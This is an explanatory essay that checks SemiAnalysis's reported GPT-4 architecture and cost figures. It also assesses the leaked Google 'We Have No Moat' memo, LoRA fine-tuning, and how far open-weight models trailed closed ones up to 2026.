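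The Decoder puts GPT-4's running cost at three times that of Davinci, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and attributes the increase to larger clusters and lower utilisation of the chips' arithmetic capacity. The number of parameters in use explains only part of the difference. Each token uses two experts, which have 222 billion parameters between them, and the attention blocks add more, so GPT-4 does about 1.3 to 1.7 times as much arithmetic per token as Davinci. Each unit of arithmetic must therefore cost about twice as much.

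The experts are one cause. Suppose the operator processes 64 requests in a batch. In a dense model, each fetched parameter serves all 64. In GPT-4, each token goes to two of the 16 experts, so an expert serves only eight tokens on average. But together the tokens probably use every expert, so the chips have to fetch almost the whole model. The groups work on a token one after another, so only eight A100s at a time are reading parameters for it, at about 16 terabytes per second. Fetching 3.6 terabytes at that rate takes over a fifth of a second, which limits each user to four or five tokens per second. To reach reading speed, OpenAI would have had to store the parameters in fewer bytes or use smaller batches, which leave more of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused.

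The architecture made GPT-4 much cheaper to run than a dense model of the same size would have been, but GPT-4 was still much more expensive to run than the model before it. OpenAI charged $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, or $60 per million, which left some margin above the running cost. Three times Patel and Ahmad's February estimate for ChatGPT would be about $5.30 per million.

### Do the training figures add up?

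A common rule is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. The Decoder does not give GPT-4's active parameter count, but its other figures imply a range. The 16 experts account for 1.776 trillion parameters. If the total rounds to 1.8 trillion, the shared parts have at most about 75 billion, and the active count is between 222 billion and roughly 300 billion.

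Patel's January report gives a typical rental price of $1.50 per A100-hour, while Patel and Ahmad used $1 in February. An A100's peak arithmetic speed is 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. The table shows what share of that peak each A100 would have needed to achieve for training to cost $63 million.

| | 222 billion active | 300 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
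| A100-hours at peak speed | 15 million | 21 million |
| Utilisation needed at $1 per hour | 24% | 33% |
| Utilisation needed at $1.50 per hour | 37% | 50% |

All four percentages are believable. Google achieved 46% when it trained PaLM, according to Patel. A dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters would have needed six to eight times as much computation for the same text.

The amount of training text also fits Patel and Wong's argument. Chinchilla, a study by Google DeepMind, suggested that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a training budget. GPT-4's figures imply 43 to 59 tokens per active parameter. Patel and Wong recommend going past the Chinchilla ratio for any model that many people will use, because a smaller model costs less each time it answers.

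The numbers could agree with each other and still be wrong, and there is little independent confirmation. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the driving-software company Comma.ai, had described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. That gives almost the same total, 1.76 trillion, with half as many experts of twice the size. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the AI software PyTorch, wrote that he might have heard the same and guessed that people were passing such information around. The two accounts may therefore come from the same source.

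OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. His figure and the $63 million estimate may cover different things. Patel's method counts only the chip time of a successful training run. It leaves out staff, data and recovery from failures, and OpenAI must also have paid for experiments before the final run. Together these could easily have cost another $37 million, so Altman's remark is better evidence for the cost of the whole project than against the estimate for the run.

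Anthropic has since given a reason to be wary of outside estimates in general. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes the later stages of training. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

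If much more capable models needed less than 10²⁶ operations in 2026, Patel and Wong's figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 is easier to believe. This is weak evidence, because another company trained GPT-4 and Patel and Wong described it from "many sources" rather than by extrapolation. The cost they gave is also consistent with Anthropic's statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

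### Why OpenAI kept the design secret

Patel and Wong open their report by accusing OpenAI of hiding GPT-4's architecture "because what they've built is replicable" rather than because of any danger to humanity. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, among others, to have models at least as capable soon. They thought OpenAI's lasting advantages were its many users, its engineers and its head start on the next model.

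OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, had already given the competitive landscape as one of two reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware and training method. The other was the safety implications of large models. Patel and Wong dispute only the second reason, and they offer no evidence about OpenAI's motives in the free part of their report. A design that is easy to copy could worry a company for both reasons, since a rival and a reckless developer would learn the same things from it.

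The GPT-4 report was right that others could build such a model. DeepSeek R1 has the same kind of architecture, with well under half the parameters reported for GPT-4.

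## The leaked Google memo on open-source AI

Patel and Ahmad published an internal memo in which a Google engineer argued that outsiders working on free models would overtake both Google and OpenAI. This claim was more radical than the one Patel and Wong made two months later, that rivals would soon match GPT-4. "We do not agree with what is written below," Patel and Ahmad wrote above the memo.

### How the memo reached print

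An anonymous person posted the memo on a public Discord server and gave permission to republish it. Patel and Ahmad said they had verified that it came from a researcher at Google. SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May 2023, after changing the formatting and removing links to Google's internal pages.

Fortune (2023) identified the author as Luke Sernau, a Google engineer who had posted the memo on an internal system in early April. According to an unnamed source, Google employees shared it thousands of times in the following weeks. The leaked text is probably not the first version, because its timeline runs to 15 April. The word "moat" in the memo's title, "We Have No Moat", is Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away from a business, as Daniel explains in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory* (2023).

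Patel and Ahmad promised to give their own opinions in a separate piece for subscribers. No known post is identified as that piece. The closest in date and subject is *On Device AI* by Patel and Wisdom (2023), published on 13 May without Ahmad's name. Patel and Wisdom argue that small models on phones and laptops cannot compete with large ones on servers, because a phone cannot spread the work of fetching the parameters across a batch of users. They calculate that an iPhone 14 could run a model of at most 4 billion parameters at reading speed, even with the parameters compressed to four bits each. The rest of their argument is behind the paywall, and Ahmad's reasons for disagreeing with the memo are not public.

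### Sernau's argument

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It published the code but not the parameters, which leaked about a week later. By 12 March someone had LLaMA running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer. The next day Stanford released Alpaca, a version that follows instructions, and the programmer Eric Wang showed how to do similar training within hours on a single gaming GPU. By 18 March LLaMA ran at a practical speed on a MacBook without using a GPU.

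Sernau thought this pace mattered more than size. Many people were making cheap improvements to small models and building on each other's work, whereas a company that retrains a giant model from scratch loses the improvements made to the old one. He therefore expected small models to overtake large ones over time. He also thought that secrecy would not protect Google, because its researchers kept leaving for competitors and taking their knowledge with them, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model once they could get an equally good one free.

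Sernau advised Google to publish the parameters of some small models and to lead the open-source community, as it had done with Android and Chrome. In the meantime, he wrote, Meta was the "one clear winner" because most outsiders were building on its architecture and it could use their improvements in its own products.

### How LoRA makes fine-tuning cheap

Much of the memo's argument rests on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method of fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The technique Sernau urged Google to study came from another large company, Microsoft, where Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021).

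A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called matrices. One with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million parameters, and ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA leaves the matrix as it is and trains two thin ones, whose product it adds to the original. If one has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and the other has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the count is:

**(4,096 × 8) + (8 × 4,096) = 65,536 trained numbers**

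That is 256 times fewer. The product of the two thin matrices is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, so LoRA can still adjust every number in the original, but not independently, because every row of the product is a mixture of the same eight rows. Eight is the rank. Hu and colleagues found that very low ranks were often enough, presumably because adapting a model to a task requires a much simpler change than building the model did.

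The file that stores the changes to GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes with rank 4 and only some of the matrices adapted. People can easily share a file that small, and Sernau noted that they can do so without passing on Meta's original parameters. Once a user adds the changes to the original matrices, the model runs as fast as before.

The savings in memory are much smaller. Training GPT-3 with LoRA still took 350 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 1.2 terabytes for ordinary fine-tuning, because the whole original model has to be loaded. LoRA also doesn't reduce the cost of producing that model. Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion, but the $100 left out what Meta had spent on LLaMA.

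Sernau addressed the limited rank by arguing that updates can accumulate, and a sum of low-rank changes can indeed have a higher rank than any one of them. But it would take at least 512 updates of rank 8 to reach the full rank of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and hundreds of separate changes are not guaranteed to work well together.

### How good were the small models?

The memo's best-known example is Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with 13 billion parameters that cost $300 to fine-tune. Its makers asked GPT-4 to grade the answers of several models. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) describes a chart of the results. With ChatGPT's score set at 100%, the original LLaMA got 68%, Alpaca 76%, Vicuna 92% and Google's Bard 93%. The three LLaMA models on the chart appeared within three weeks of one another. Sernau admitted that the evaluation method was "suspect" but thought Vicuna was clearly better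 than its predecessors.

Human judges compared Koala, a similar model from Berkeley that cost $100 to train, with ChatGPT. In more than half of the comparisons, they preferred Koala or had no preference. Sernau wrote in the heading for this result that real humans "can't tell the difference", which is too strong. The measure counts every tie in Koala's favour. The judges preferred ChatGPT slightly more often than Koala, so ChatGPT would have scored higher by the same measure.

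Within weeks, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that human judges could be as misleading as GPT-4. The group, which included one of Koala's makers, fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, the approach behind Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala. About 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, the models did no better than before the fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the judges often missed their errors.

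Using a larger original model helped, but adding more imitation data did not. Gudibande and colleagues explain that fine-tuning used only about a thousandth as much text as the original training, too little to supply the missing knowledge. They had more success with a narrower goal, training a model on some 6,000 questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia, after which it came close to ChatGPT on similar questions. Sernau therefore had a good case for cheap specialised models, but not for a cheap general replacement for ChatGPT.

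Gudibande and colleagues cite the memo as "Patel and Ahmad, 2023" to support the view that the top AI companies would soon have no competitive advantage. The citation attributes to Patel and Ahmad an opinion they had explicitly rejected.

Patel later criticised the same kind of work, again without Ahmad, in *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023). He and Nishball complained that open-source researchers were using large models to fine-tune small ones for leaderboards that reward style over accuracy. They thought open models could compete only if their makers adopted techniques such as mixtures of experts and trained on clean datasets of more than 10 trillion tokens.

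### How far behind are open models now?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), SemiAnalysis measured how long open-weight models took to catch up. It tested models from three periods and combined the results into scores out of 100. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, released after the memo, scored 39.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, the sort of model that ran ChatGPT at the time, scored 75.7. That is a large gap, given that Sernau had called the best small models "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". Open models did not close it in these tests until July 2024, with a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that was about 30 times the size of Vicuna.

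After that the delays became shorter. An open model needed eight and a half months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the latest period, one open model passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and another passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues say the delay halves from one period to the next, though both of the latest delays are more than half of eight and a half months.

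An open model can match an older model and still trail the newest one, so other researchers estimate how far behind open models are at a given time. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability and has another index for cyber capabilities, according to its *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute has also studied cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

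| Estimate | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| General index, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| General index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |
| Cyber capabilities, August 2026 (Semafor) | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

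The lag is about twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, probably because developers can train their models for tests whose questions they can see. Cloutier and colleagues have the same worry about their own scores. They write that the open model Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but that they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

Sernau was therefore right that the big companies could not keep their methods to themselves for long. But open models have never taken a clear lead, and they narrowed the gap by getting larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026), which is over 200 times as many as Vicuna and more than GPT-4 reportedly had. The training data grew as well. Sernau expected small, carefully chosen datasets to matter more than quantity, but the Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen2.5, one of the open models that came close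 to GPT-4o, on 18 trillion tokens. Training on this scale is much closer to what Patel and Nishball had recommended.

Small models have improved too. In November 2026 Willison was running a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 on a laptop. But Alibaba had already trained the model, so Willison only had to download it.

### Who pays, and who earns

Sernau wrote that the barrier to entry had fallen to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". That was a fair description of fine-tuning, but companies with large budgets train the leading open models. In 2026 these companies were mostly Chinese, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Z.ai (the maker of GLM).

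Their reasons for giving the models away resemble the strategy Sernau recommended to Google. Zhou and colleagues explain that US export controls leave DeepSeek with few chips to serve users. By publishing its models, it can keep its chips for research while other companies run the models and make it better known. Use of DeepSeek's models on other companies' servers grew almost twentyfold in the months after R1 came out, while the share that DeepSeek served itself kept falling.

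The prediction that people would not pay for restricted models has failed so far. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since the general release of its programming tool, Claude Code, in May 2025. They describe Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly that open models had only recently begun to challenge by August 2026. Sernau could reply that the free alternatives were not yet as good. Those alternatives also cost money to use, because someone has to pay for the chips that run them. Tunguz calculates that the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper to use than GPT-5.2, though the cheapest cost about 90% less.

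Customers may also be paying for more than the model. Interconnects' *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats* argued in reply to the memo that the two companies' advantage lay in users' habits and the data from their requests. Cloutier and colleagues give a similar reason for preferring Fable, which is that Anthropic has built better products around it.

Google and OpenAI partly followed Sernau's advice. Google began releasing small open-weight models, called Gemma, in February 2024. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, which Willison called "really good". Both companies kept their most capable models closed.

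Free labour from the open-source community has not given Meta the clear lead that Sernau expected. Llama was the leading family of open models for a time, but Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, shortly after DeepSeek R1 drew wide praise, and developers no longer depend on Meta for a good model to build on. Meta is still a serious competitor. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis ranked its Muse Spark 1.2 above Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google's newest model at the time.

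### Is control over models a fiction?

Google and OpenAI restricted how people could use their models, but Sernau wrote in the memo that "this control is a fiction", because anyone with a forbidden purpose could choose a free model instead.

This argument has considerable merit, because a company can cut off a user's access to a closed model but can't recall an open one that thousands of people have downloaded. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards with further training, which LoRA makes cheap. If open models trail by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, restricting a closed model delays wide access to a dangerous capability by about that long, unless the developers of open models also withhold it.

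Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, disagreed with the memo in an interview for The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (2023). He confirmed that the memo was real, though he had not read it in detail, and expected Google to stay ahead because of its record of breakthroughs. He also raised the safety concern that open access could let people who lack the skill to build a powerful system adapt someone else's. He called this danger "quite theoretical" at the time, but expected it to become important as systems grew more capable.

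That concern is a reason to be careful about releasing the next model, even if nobody can take back the last one. Sernau's argument covers only abilities that free models already have. For newer abilities, a delay of several months can help a great deal if software companies use the time to find and fix weaknesses that a new model could exploit.

The size of the best open models also allows some control over who uses them. Even at four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so holding it in memory requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people who want to use it have to rely on a company to run it, and that company can refuse them. A criminal group or a government could still rent or buy the hardware.

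Sernau's advice would have weakened control further, since every company that publishes its models because others already do gives the next company the same excuse. LLaMA's parameters leaked in 2023, but the leading open models of 2026 are public because a handful of companies chose to publish them. Those companies, or their governments, could decide to keep the next ones private.
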